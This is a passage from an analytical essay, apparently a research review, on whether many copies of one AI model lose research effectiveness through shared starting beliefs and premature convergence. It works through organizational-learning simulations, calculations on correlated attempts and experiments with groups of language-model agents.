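| Socialization rate (p1) | 0.1 to 0.9 | Near 1, if copies accept what the forum records |
| Average path length | 1 in a full network, about 34 in the line | 1 |
| Looking at others' work | Every round, or as rarely as one round in ten | Every round |
| Copying error | None, or a fixed chance of error | None for text and code |
| Starting variety | Every member starts at random | Little, since the weights are the same and often the prompt too |

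The high socialization rate is a conjecture, because a copy may doubt a claim it reads from another copy. The developer controls the path length between copies and how often they look at each other's work, and could change both quickly.

Copies of one AI model differ most from the agents in the learning models in their starting variety. Real copies vary somewhat, and only experiments can show how much, but the case with no variety is easy to work out. The three calculations below are derived from the learning models' rules and probability theory. They are not measurements of AI systems, and neither March nor Lazer and Friedman published them.

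### March's organization with identical members

Suppose all 50 members of March's organization start with the same beliefs about the 30 questions: 20 right answers, six wrong ones and four blanks. The code starts blank, so every member has more right answers than the code, and they all vote the same way. On each of the 26 questions they answer, the margin of the vote, k, is 50. Even if the code learns slowly (p2 = 0.1), the chance that it is still blank on that question after one vote is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

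The code soon holds the members' 20 right answers and their six errors. No member then has more right answers than the code, so the code stops changing. The members' answers don't change either, because on every question the code was either blank or in agreement with them, so the organization ends up with the same answers one member had at the start.

This organization starts with two-thirds of its answers right, whereas members of the one that Chanda and colleagues simulated started with only a third right on average. But their organization of mostly slow learners finished with more than 80% right, because its members made different mistakes and could correct one another.

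The socialization rate has no effect on this result. Slow learning helped March's organization by preserving differences, but the copies have none to preserve. Turnover doesn't help either if each newcomer is another copy. If reality changes, the copies' beliefs go steadily out of date until somebody gives them new information or replaces the model.

Small differences between copies do little to correct the errors they share. Suppose that the copies' common answers are right on 20 questions and wrong on ten, and that each copy independently departs from the common answer on 10% of questions. The first vote almost certainly gives the code the common answers. By chance, about nine of the 50 copies then have more right answers than the code. Each of these nine is right on about two of the ten questions that the code gets wrong. On any one of those ten questions, only about a fifth of the nine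 are right, so the next vote keeps the error about 98% of the time. With p1 = 0.9, one period of learning removes nine-tenths of the departures.

Members who experiment, as Rodan's did, could escape from this. The result for identical members depends on March's assumption that nobody ever tries anything.

### A hundred climbers on one spot

Lazer and Friedman's agents do experiment. Copies that share one 20-bit solution start roughly where the full network arrives after its first round. Each copy tests one random bit per round, so the chance that at least one of 100 copies tests any given bit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. When only one change would still improve the solution, a lone agent needs 20 rounds on average to find it, while the copies nearly always find it in one. A lone agent on a peak needs about 72 rounds on average to try all 20 bits and learn that none of them helps, while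 the copies usually need one.

But they can climb only to a peak that is reachable from their common starting point. In Kauffman and Weinberger's three-bit landscape, described earlier, the only improvement on 001, which scores 0.50, is 011, at 0.53, and the only improvement on 011 is 111, at 0.70. Copies that start at 001 therefore never reach the highest peak, 100, at 0.83, however many there are. If the common starting point is random, the group reaches the highest peak 62.5% of the time whatever its size, although a larger group climbs faster. Two climbers who start at independent random points and compare results only at the end reach it 86% of the time, and four do so 98% of the time.

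A fully connected group with 100 random starting points does only a little better than the copies, because it climbs from just the best of those points.

Slower sharing could still help identical copies in this model. Early in a climb, several different changes would usually improve a solution, so copies that worked alone for a while would make different changes and might end on different peaks. Instant sharing erases these differences every round. But in March's model, identical members gain nothing from slower sharing because nothing makes them differ.

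The figure of 99.4% also assumes that copies choose their tests at random. A language model tests what looks promising, and the same thing may look promising to every copy. If each copy tests the same favourite bit half of the time and otherwise picks at random, the chance that the group tests any other given bit falls to 92%. If copies choose the favourite 90% of the time, the chance falls to 39%, and the group also loses much of its speed. A project described by InfoQ (2026) shows some sign of this tendency. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had copies of Claude write a C compiler and let each decide what to do. In most cases, Claude took up the "next most obvious" problem.

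### What a hundred similar attempts are worth

Neither model has a setting for attempts that are similar but not identical. A simple way to describe them is to split the quality of each attempt into a part that all copies share and a part of its own:

quality = μ + σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · E)

Here μ is the average quality of an attempt and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much attempts vary in quality. Z is the luck that all the copies share, such as whether the method the model tends to use suits the problem, and E is the luck of one attempt. Both are drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve. The correlation ρ between any two attempts is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

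Shared luck raises or lowers all attempts together, so it can't make the best one stand out, and on average it adds nothing. The expected quality of the best of N attempts is therefore

μ + σ√(1 − ρ) · m_N

where m_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m_N as 2.508 for N = 100 and 1.267 for N = 6. With ρ = 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the best of 100 copies is expected to be about 1.25σ above average. Six independent attempts would do as well.

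| Correlation ρ | Expected best of 100 attempts | Independent attempts that do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51σ above average | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.17σ | 41 |
| 0.5 | 1.77σ | 16 |
| 0.75 | 1.25σ | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.79σ | 3 |

With ρ = 0.75, a thousand copies would reach 1.62σ, which matches 12 independent attempts. There is no ceiling, but each doubling adds less.

A better-known formula gives a much lower count because it measures how precisely the attempts estimate an average, such as a model's benchmark score, while a research group usually wants only the best result. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this formula, a correction from survey research, to repeated attempts by one model. They find that N correlated attempts are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.75, 100 attempts are equivalent to about 1.3 independent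 ones.

Nobody seems to have measured the ρ that this calculation needs, so 0.75 is only an illustration. Bay and Yearick report two correlations for whether attempts are right or wrong. The first was 0.0007, between repeated runs of a small Llama model on a fixed mathematics problem. The model's strength or weakness on that problem is the same in every run, so it can't appear as a correlation between runs. The low figure therefore doesn't show that copies are as varied as different researchers. The second correlation, from attempts pooled across many problems, was between 0.4 and 0.6, but mainly because some problems are harder than others, and hard problems can be hard for unrelated researchers too. We still need a comparison between copies of one model and independent researchers on the same problems.

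The negative correlations reported in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) are an artefact of its formula, so they are not evidence that copies are already varied enough. Nitarach had language models attempt 50 olympiad-level problems several times each, and reports a negative correlation between attempts in all 19 cases where he could calculate one. For any mixture of right and wrong answers among N attempts, the formula returns −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight.

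His scores are more informative. With eight attempts per problem and a majority vote, a single prompt solved 39.3 problems on average, and three mixtures of four prompts solved 40, 40 and 38. Varying the instructions thus made little difference, perhaps because the alternative prompts were weaker when used alone.

The formula for the best attempt also assumes that the group can tell which attempt is best. In one set of Bay and Yearick's data, the model made 256 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. More attempts keep helping when a reliable check, such as a proof checker, can identify a correct one. Without such a check, a vote among copies soon settles on the answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong.

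### Competing for first place

A second model in March's 1991 article shows when it is worth giving up some average performance for more variation. One organization competes with N others for first place, and each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. If all of them have the same distribution, each wins with probability 1/(N + 1).

With a single rival, a higher average always improves the organization's chances, and the spread of its results doesn't matter unless the averages differ. Spread matters more as the number of rivals grows, because the winner will have an exceptional result. March writes that the average becomes irrelevant in the limit.

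An example based on his assumptions shows how quickly this happens. The rivals' results have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reliable competitor's results are better on average, at 0.5, but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of rivals | Chance of winning if like the rivals | Reliable competitor's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.06% |

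March expected close collaboration and good communication to raise an organization's average performance but also to reduce its variability. This would make the organization less likely to come first among many. The best of several independent projects might therefore beat one coordinated effort, even if their average result was worse. A thousand copies that share everything are an extreme case of such coordination. Lower variability is a greater disadvantage when there are many competitors. A group that hopes to be the first of hundreds to solve a famous problem needs an exceptional result, while a company that competes with one other to provide a dependable service should care mostly about its average.

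The number of attempts inside a group has a similar effect. Lowering ρ from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the expected best of two attempts by 0.12σ, but the expected best of 100 by 0.52σ. A developer with 100 copies could therefore accept a method that lowered ρ this much even if it made the average attempt up to half a standard deviation worse, while a developer with two copies could accept a loss of only about 0.12σ.

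### The case for instant sharing

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) is much more optimistic about copies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a firm in which AI systems do all the work and management. The firm could copy its best engineer a million times, including the judgement and tacit knowledge that people take years to pass on. A central model could learn what every copy learns and share it with the others, so good ideas would spread immediately and without distortion. Patel also expects a larger population to produce more innovations, partly through lucky mistakes. He says he is 25% sure that such firms would work this way.

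Part of his argument is that the simulations leave out obstacles to sharing. Lazer and Friedman's agents can read any contact's solution perfectly and without effort, whereas a useful method in a human firm may never spread beyond the department that invented it. In Miller, Zhao and Calantone's model, tacit knowledge passes only through direct contact. That limit would disappear if copies could write all of that knowledge into a shared record.

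Much of what a firm learns also consists of facts that add to each other rather than compete. If one copy finds out why a customer cancelled and another finds out why a program is slow, sharing both facts doesn't make any copy abandon a promising idea. In Shore and colleagues' experiment, the tightly clustered groups that gathered facts efficiently earned the most, although they produced fewer theories.

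Patel's point about population is weaker. He relies on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and on historical data in which larger societies produced more ideas, but the people in those societies differed from one another. If copies' attempts have a correlation of 0.75, 100 copies have about the same chance of an outstanding result as six independent people. Perfect copying also removes one source of lucky mistakes. Patel does allow for some variety, since he expects firms to use specialized copies and suggests that they might adjust departments' computing power according to their results.

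In a later interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, Patel himself suggested that human teams may be more diverse than teams of AIs. Sutskever expected diminishing returns from literal copies of himself, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". But he also thought that agents who could inspect one another's work might respond to competition by choosing different approaches. If so, faster sharing would increase variety, because each agent would know sooner what to avoid. Lazer and Friedman's agents never avoid a solution because others are using it. But identical copies might all read the forum, reason in the same way and move to the same alternative.

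### The case for different models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that a diverse group of AI agents is more likely to make major discoveries than one very capable model. They draw on work by Lazer and Friedman, Zollman and others. They expect a diverse group to consider more hypotheses and to keep considering them for longer, and they think some members can take risks while others check the evidence conservatively.

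Research on peptic ulcers is an example of premature convergence. For decades, researchers disagreed over whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. An influential study in 1954 appeared to rule out bacteria, and most of the field stopped looking for a bacterial cause. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. If every researcher had weighed the 1954 study the same way, as copies of one model might, there might have been no dissenters.

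Singer and Garzino Demo also point out that diversity should have fewer drawbacks for AI groups than for human ones. People who think differently often find it hard to work together, but models don't have this problem, and a line of research that would take people years might need only some extra computing. This is a good reply to the objection that transient diversity delays agreement, at least where the work is mostly thinking. It is weaker for slow laboratory experiments, which take an AI group as long as a human one.

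They are less clear about whether one model could supply the diversity. They argue that asking a model to criticize its own reasoning is not enough, because the critic has the same gaps in its training. But their list of ways to make agents differ includes more random sampling and different assigned perspectives, as well as different training data and architectures. They write that assigned perspectives can provide the benefits of diversity with a single underlying model. The two claims are compatible if a new perspective changes which ideas a copy considers but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Prompting copies to take different perspectives would then help broaden a narrow search but do much less to correct an error they all share.

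The argument's main weakness is the assumption that diversity helps on hard problems in general. In the simulations cited to support it, the benefits depend on the copying rule, the landscape and the noise. The kind of diversity also matters. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that adding agents to groups that voted or debated brought diminishing returns, which set in later when the agents differed, but that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved performance. A mixed group that includes much weaker models may be more varied and still do worse.

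### Where the prediction fails

On a problem with a single peak, copies lose nothing by starting from the same point, since every starting point leads to the same solution. They may gain more from sharing than Lazer and Friedman's rules allow. The bits don't interact when K = 0, so 100 copies could test nearly all of them in one round, pool the results and correct every wrong bit they found in a single step. Lazer and Friedman's agents would instead copy the best single improvement and search again from there.

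Short deadlines also favour copies, as they favoured Lazer and Friedman's full network, which led until about round 18. The longer each test takes, the longer such a lead lasts for an AI group. Copies that can check an idea in seconds could pass the equivalent of round 18 within minutes, but if each test is a week-long training run, the project might end before they reach it.

Tasks that split into separately checkable parts are a third exception, and Carlini's compiler project is an example. According to Anthropic's account, parallel work was trivial while many different tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Later, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile. But when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which was one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used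 GCC, an established compiler, as a reference so that the agents could work on different parts of the kernel. The agents had duplicated work rather than converged prematurely, since they had not settled on an inferior solution. Still, the episode shows how quickly identical agents can lose the benefit of working in parallel when they no longer have separate parts of a task to work on. The 45 agents that found many software vulnerabilities through a shared forum also had a task with many separate parts.

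The prediction weakens if copies start from different places. A copy that has read different documents or received a different suggestion may hold beliefs that the others lack, and March's organizational code can then learn from it. In Lazer and Friedman's full network, however, differences in starting point last only one round. Real copies may be slower to abandon their own work, since in Wen and colleagues' study, copies that shared findings and code still made more progress when they started with different suggestions.

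## Can copies pool what they know without all trying the same thing?

In March's model and in Lazer and Friedman's, a member who learns of a better answer adopts it, so sharing that answer can reduce the number of members trying something else. Copies of an AI model don't have to follow this rule. A copy can read on the forum that one method is ahead and still work on another. Pooling information (combining everyone's findings into one estimate of how promising each option is) can then be a separate step from choosing actions (deciding who tries what).

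Suppose exactly one of three methods works, and the pooled evidence gives them probabilities of working of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three copies can each try one method.

| Rule | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All try the likeliest method | 50% | 50% |
| Each draws a method at random, using the pooled probabilities | 38% | 73% |
| Each tries a different method | 33% | 100% |

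The group's chance of success under a fixed plan is the sum of the probabilities of the different methods it tries, so a second copy trying the same method adds nothing. With only two copies, the group would succeed 50% of the time if both tried the most likely method and 80% if they split up. All the rules in the table use the same information.

### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) analysed a larger case in which the information starts out scattered. A prize is equally likely to be in any of 16 boxes. Each of eight searchers receives an independent clue, which names the right box with probability 0.2 and any particular wrong box with probability 0.8/15 (about 0.053). Each searcher opens one box, all at the same time, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize. If they pool their clues, the box named by the most clues is the most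 likely to hold the prize.

| Rule | Chance that a given searcher is right | Chance that the group succeeds | Different boxes opened, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open the likeliest box | 38% | 38% | 1 |
| Each follows their own clue | 20% | 83% | 6.2 |
| A planner assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 11% | 86% | 8 |
| Eight different boxes, ignoring the clues | 6% | 50% | 8 |

Having everyone act on the single best pooled answer almost doubles each searcher's chance of finding the prize, raising the average number who find it from 1.6 to 3.1 of the eight. But the group needs only one searcher to find it, and it does far worse this way than when searchers follow their own clues, because all eight succeed or fail together. The planner does best by keeping every box that a clue names and moving only the searchers who would have opened the same box as someone else, about two of the eight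 on average.

Whatever the numbers, the one-answer rule can never beat searchers who follow their own clues in this model. The most-named box has at least one clue pointing to it, so whenever the one-answer rule succeeds, searchers who followed their own clues would have succeeded too. With N searchers and clues of accuracy p, therefore,

chance of success under the one-answer rule ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

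Nakajima also proves that a group with L attempts cannot do better than trying the L options that are most probable given its information. Any other plan either repeats an option or replaces one of these with a less probable one.

The paradox disappears when evidence is plentiful. With 256 boxes, 128 searchers and the same 20% accuracy, the right box receives about 26 clues on average and each wrong one about 0.4, so the one-answer rule almost always succeeds. If clues instead become less accurate as the number of boxes grows, so that the right box stays only 3.75 times as likely to be named as any given wrong one, the rule's success rate falls towards zero. Nakajima expects frontier science to resemble this second case, but the model provides no evidence of that.

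### Less communication, random explorers and rewards

In Nakajima's analysis, sparse networks preserve variety only by keeping searchers from seeing information that a planner could use. That information would help little in the main example, where searchers who never communicate succeed 83% of the time and the best possible use of their pooled clues adds less than three percentage points. A group that cannot assign tasks would do much better by not sharing than by sharing and following the leader. The model has only one round, so it leaves out what Lazer and Friedman's agents gain by improving their own solutions for longer.

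Having only some searchers follow the shared recommendation doesn't help either, because each one who switches gives up their own clue and opens a box that someone else has already named. The first to switch lowers the group's chance of success by 4.1 percentage points.

Uninformed explorers don't help in the main example either. If one of the eight ignores their clue and opens a random box, the group's chance falls from 83% to 80%, because a random box is right only 6% of the time. This assumes the other seven follow different clues. If all eight would otherwise open the same box, sending one of them to a random box raises the group's chance from 38% to about 42%. Random exploration could therefore help copies that would all do the same thing.

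Rewards can partly replace a planner. When self-interested searchers see all the clues and split the prize equally among those who find it, they spread out somewhat and succeed 60% of the time. This figure assumes that they all choose at random with the same probabilities, because nothing distinguishes one searcher from another. Nakajima also considers a rule that pays a searcher only if nobody else opened the right box. Under this rule, if each searcher settles on one box and the arrangement is stable, it matches the planner's choice. Identical copies would still need a way to decide who takes which box, but a developer could number them and have copy 5 try the fifth-ranked option.

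### When the clues are copies

Eight copies of one model may not provide eight independent clues. Nakajima models shared sources by having each searcher repeat a common clue with probability c and otherwise receive an independent one.

| Chance of repeating the common clue (c) | Each follows their own clue | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 62% |
| 1 | 20% | 57% |

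The more alike the searchers are, the more a planner helps. But the planner does better than searchers who follow their own clues only because it can assign boxes that nobody named. Nakajima's planner has a complete list of boxes, whereas a research group has to think of its options before anyone can assign them.

Repeated clues can also make the pooled ranking wrong if the group simply counts them. At c = 0.4, a box that two searchers name is about 22% more likely to hold the prize than one that the other six name, because the six may be repeating a single wrong clue, while two independent clues rarely agree on a wrong box. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a real case in which repeated runs of one AI agent all inherited the same incomplete database entry. A majority vote in any random sample of three agents would have picked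 a material that the researchers had to exclude, but a list of everything the three proposed would have had a 98% chance of including the best material that remained.

### One adviser for a hundred scientists

An AI adviser that many researchers consult influences what each of them tries next, much as a planner does by assigning options directly. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 scientists on NK landscapes with 20 decisions (N = 20) and K = 5 or 9. The adviser can help with 10 of the decisions, and each scientist has the expertise to change 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 alone.

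In each round, a scientist has a 10% or 20% chance of looking at their most successful contact's solution. Otherwise, the scientist either consults the adviser or tests one change without help. The share of these remaining rounds spent consulting the adviser ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%. Scientists accept a change only if it raises their own score, so bad advice wastes a round but doesn't directly lower their score.

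In the simplest version, the adviser passes on the best performer's settings for the ten decisions it covers. Whether this works depends on how separate those decisions are from the other ten. In the example of activities A, B and C, suppose the adviser covers A and B, and the best performer has adopted all three. The adviser then tells everyone to adopt A and B. A scientist who has adopted only C rises from 0.45 to 0.90. One who has adopted nothing would fall from 0.50 to 0.35, so they reject the advice and have wasted a round.

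Fazelpour and colleagues measure this separateness by the share of dependencies that stay within the same half of the problem, counting each decision's dependence on itself. They compared communities with and without the adviser, running each setting 1,000 times. The main results are for K = 9:

- When at least 80% of dependencies stayed within a half, low or moderate use of the adviser raised the community's final average score.
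- At 70% or less, the adviser brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use lowered the final score.
- Scientists who could change only five decisions alone kept a small part of their early gains. For those who could change 15, the early gains often turned into losses.

Uniform advice reduced transient diversity by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this diversity as the average number of decisions on which two scientists differed, added up over the run. The loss was largest on separable problems, where final scores often improved. Less variety therefore did no harm when the shared advice was good for almost everyone. This is another exception to the principle that longer-lasting diversity improves a group's final solution.

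They also tried an adviser that picked at random among the top tenth of performers. This adviser worked well when the two halves were completely independent, but not when they were closely connected, because a randomly chosen leader's settings fit another scientist's work no better than the top leader's do.

With fitted advice, the adviser tells each scientist which single change, among the ten decisions it covers, would most improve that scientist's own solution. This raised final scores under a much wider range of conditions than uniform advice did, and at low rates of use it maintained or slightly increased diversity. In a separate test, the adviser again passed on a colleague's settings for all ten decisions, but chose the colleague whose settings best suited the scientist asking. This did substantially better than uniform advice, so much of the benefit came from matching the advice to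 the scientist.

The fitted adviser knows exactly how every change it considers would affect the score, which no real adviser does. Fazelpour and colleagues report that a version that sometimes recommended a random change performed only slightly worse. Fitted advice also depends on the scientists already having different solutions. Two copies with the same current solution would receive the same advice and make the same change, so the adviser can only preserve variety that already exists among the copies.

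### Can copies propose different options?

The evidence is mixed on whether copies can supply the variety themselves. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions of a language model tend to produce less diverse ideas than separate people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the ideas in published papers with ideas that models produced from earlier related work. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range.

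Chance does create some differences between copies. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight independent runs of one model started from the same point on the same task, and their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The gaps remained wide even after the runs used much more compute, which suggests they had settled on different approaches.

By contrast, the four agents in *Athanor* (2026), which worked as a team to improve a language model through further training, all chose the same main source of data within an hour. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets. Since they could read one another's files, they may have copied the choice rather than reached it separately.

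A planner could also mistake superficial differences for real ones. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) tracked an AI agent's proposals over 300 steps of automated research. Their surface variety hardly changed, but the variety of the underlying methods fell as much as if the agent had gone from about six equally common methods to about three. A planner that gave each copy a different-looking proposal might therefore have them all test much the same thing.

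Asking directly for unusual ideas can work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct faults in smaller models. In two extra runs, a method was accepted only if another model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to 65 out of 100, well above the scores for human researchers' ideas, and the methods performed as well or better on the target benchmarks. In a broader test of behaviour, one of the two novel methods did much better than the usual one and the other did worse.

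Putting a coordinating agent in charge may not be enough to stop copies from all trying the same thing. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined groups of agents, some of them directed by a coordinating agent, and the remedies it tested did not reduce the risks from the agents' similar behaviour.

### Can they rank the options?

Language models can now predict, to some extent, which experiments will work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs and asked five models to predict each program's new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the actual changes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), ordinary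 models did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas, although a specially built system was right 77% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how accurate a planner needs to be. Suppose the quality of 100 independent options follows a bell curve, and eight copies test options and keep the best. The table gives the expected quality of the option they keep, in standard deviations above the average option.

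| Correlation between predicted and actual quality | All eight test the top-ranked option | Each tests one of the top eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ability to rank) | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.36 (Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models) | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 (perfect ranking) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Spreading out helps most when the ranking is poor, so a group can benefit from it without very accurate predictions, but the options need to differ. If luck has a correlation of 0.75 across the options, as in the earlier example of similar attempts, every figure in the table falls by half.

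The correlation of 0.70 may also be higher than it would be in real research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and telling these from attempted improvements is probably easier than ranking serious proposals. GPT-6 Astra's predictions also varied in accuracy between tasks, explaining 81% of the variation in outcomes on one task and only 2% on another.

While developing their system, Wen and colleagues tried something close to a complete plan by having Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Copies that worked from this pool made much less progress than copies given only vague directions. Most of the ideas came from a few directions, and further sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and the copies kept spending computing time on them when they would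 otherwise have changed course after the first bad results. Assigning broad directions and letting each copy adjust its plans avoided much of this waste.

Even broad assignments do not always help. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, groups of five copies shared a forum, and groups that explored a wider range of methods did not score higher. Scores also did not improve when human researchers gave the five copies different directions. In one run without the forum, the best method achieved 17% of the possible improvement instead of 23%, but repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than six percentage points.

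One possible reason is that the published literature already pointed to methods that worked. When the fault was sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of the copies' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On two of the ten faults, though, the copies switched from their first choice to a different kind of training once it performed better.

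## What have experiments with groups of language-model agents found?

In an experiment by He and colleagues, copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played Mason and Watts's oil-search game on the same eight networks as the human players. A separate instance of the model filled each of the 16 positions in a network. The rules were the same as in the human game, but the copies played on 60 newly generated maps of 101 by 101 cells. Twenty maps had one main peak, 20 had a main peak and three lower ones, and 20 had a main peak and eight lower ones. The copies played every map on every network, for a total of 480 games.

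In the first round, the copies chose the exact centre of the map 7,677 times out of 7,680. The centre is a reasonable guess for a single player who knows nothing, because no peak can be very far from it. But when all 16 copies in a group choose it, 15 of the guesses are wasted. On the hardest maps, about 5% of the cells score 80 or more out of 100, so one random guess has about a 5% chance of hitting such a cell, while 16 random guesses have a 56% chance of hitting at least one.

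The prompt described each copy as one member of a network and gave it a number, so the copies had enough information to divide the map among themselves. But it also instructed each copy to maximize its own payoff, not the group's. He and colleagues suggest that the model did not reason about where the other copies would start, though they accept that the model may simply prefer midpoints.

A second set of 480 games added one sentence to the first prompt, telling each copy to start at random. This raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3 points.

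For comparison, He and colleagues ran two Bayesian optimizers on the same maps. These standard search programs use all earlier guesses to estimate each cell's payoff and the uncertainty of that estimate, then pick a promising cell. The ranges in the first two rows cover the three levels of difficulty.

| | Copies, default prompt | Copies, random start | Bayesian optimizers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
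| Games in which the group found a cell worth 99 or more | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% | Not comparable |
| Average payoff in the last round | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 | Not comparable |
| Guesses close to a contact's previous guess | 77% | 86% | 74–75% | 54% |
| Average distance between players at the end, in cells | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 10 |

The human players searched different maps, so their payoffs cannot be set beside the others.

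A tight cluster at the end of a game is a problem only if the group hasn't found the best cell. The optimizers finished as close together as the copies did, but they had nearly always found that cell first. With the default prompt, the copies gathered in one place without having found it in roughly half to three-quarters of the games, even though they knew from the prompt that the best cell was worth exactly 100. This is premature convergence as defined here. Random starts reduced it to about a quarter to a third of games.

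The agents also seem to have copied less selectively than people. Among individual players, the correlation between copying and payoff was 0.25 for agents with the default prompt, 0.42 for agents with random starts and 0.69 for people. He and colleagues infer that the agents often moved next to a contact regardless of how well that contact was doing. This inference is shaky because the measure cannot distinguish copying from staying put in these games either.

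### Did the network matter?

When the copies started at random, their average payoff over the game fell by 1.37 points for each additional step of average path length (p = 0.003). It fell by only 0.41 points when they started at the centre, which could easily be chance. He and colleagues conclude that the common start partly explains why the network made no difference to the default group. This is plausible, because identical members of March's organization gain nothing from slower learning either. But the two slopes differ by 0.96 points, and the paper's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.5 on that difference, so the network may have mattered about equally in both groups.

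By the last round, it had no detectable effect in either. Most copies were in the same region within a few rounds, and after that they got little new information from their contacts.

Inefficient networks gained no advantage on the harder maps, although Lazer and Friedman's simulations suggest they would. But this is a weak test of their prediction. Every player had only three contacts, so none of the networks resembled a forum that every copy reads. The games also ended after 15 rounds, but Lazer and Friedman's fully connected network kept its lead until about round 18.

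The experiment used one model, one basic prompt and one kind of task, and other models may not tend to start at the centre. gpt-oss-120b is also weaker than the Claude models in the research runs described below. He and colleagues cite a study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in which models that reason before answering explored bandit problems much as people do, as long as the payoffs stayed fixed.

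Before this experiment, Nisioti and colleagues (2022) studied reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*. The agents had to combine items into new ones, such as earth and water into mud, and the researchers varied the network through which the agents shared experience. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), language models played a similar game, Little Alchemy 2, alone and in groups with different connections. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* cites that study as evidence that language models copy one another imperfectly and after a delay. Imperfect and delayed copying both preserved variety in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but the model copies on the oil map still bunched together quickly. The review also cites Shen and colleagues (2025), who found that moderately sparse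 networks worked best for groups of language models.

### How varied are the ideas that copies propose?

Copies have more room to differ in open-ended research, where they can propose anything, than in a map task, where a player can only name a cell. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much models' answers differ in such research. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 50 papers in materials science and 52 in biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper. To calculate how similar any two answers were, they used a program that turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Identical answers have a similarity of 1.

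On the materials papers, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for two answers from different companies' models. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. Ten identical answers score 1, and ten entirely unrelated ones score 10. On the materials papers, ten answers from one model scored 2.9, and one answer from each of ten models scored 3.6. On the biology papers, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1. Using ten different models instead of ten copies of one therefore raised the effective number of hypotheses by only about a fifth to a quarter.

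The low scores themselves are harder to interpret, because answers that extend the same paper will share much of its subject and vocabulary, whoever writes them. Ten answers that all had a similarity of 0.72 to one another would score about 3.1, and even at a similarity of 0.5 they would score only 5.3. Bisht and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so their experiment shows that mixing models added little variety, but not how far either set fell short of a group of people. It also doesn't measure the correlation ρ from the earlier calculation, which concerns how good the attempts are. Two similar hypotheses can differ greatly in quality if one detail decides whether they work.

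In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents discuss their ideas before making a proposal. They collected more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly from groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents with assigned roles. They held 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting, and each discussion ended in one proposal.

As the number of agents in a discussion rose from three to seven, the effective number of distinct proposals increased only from about 3.1 to 3.3. This figure measures variety between the results of separate discussions, not the range of ideas one group considered. Within a single discussion, the agents' ideas spread out somewhat over the rounds, although the group kept to the same general direction.

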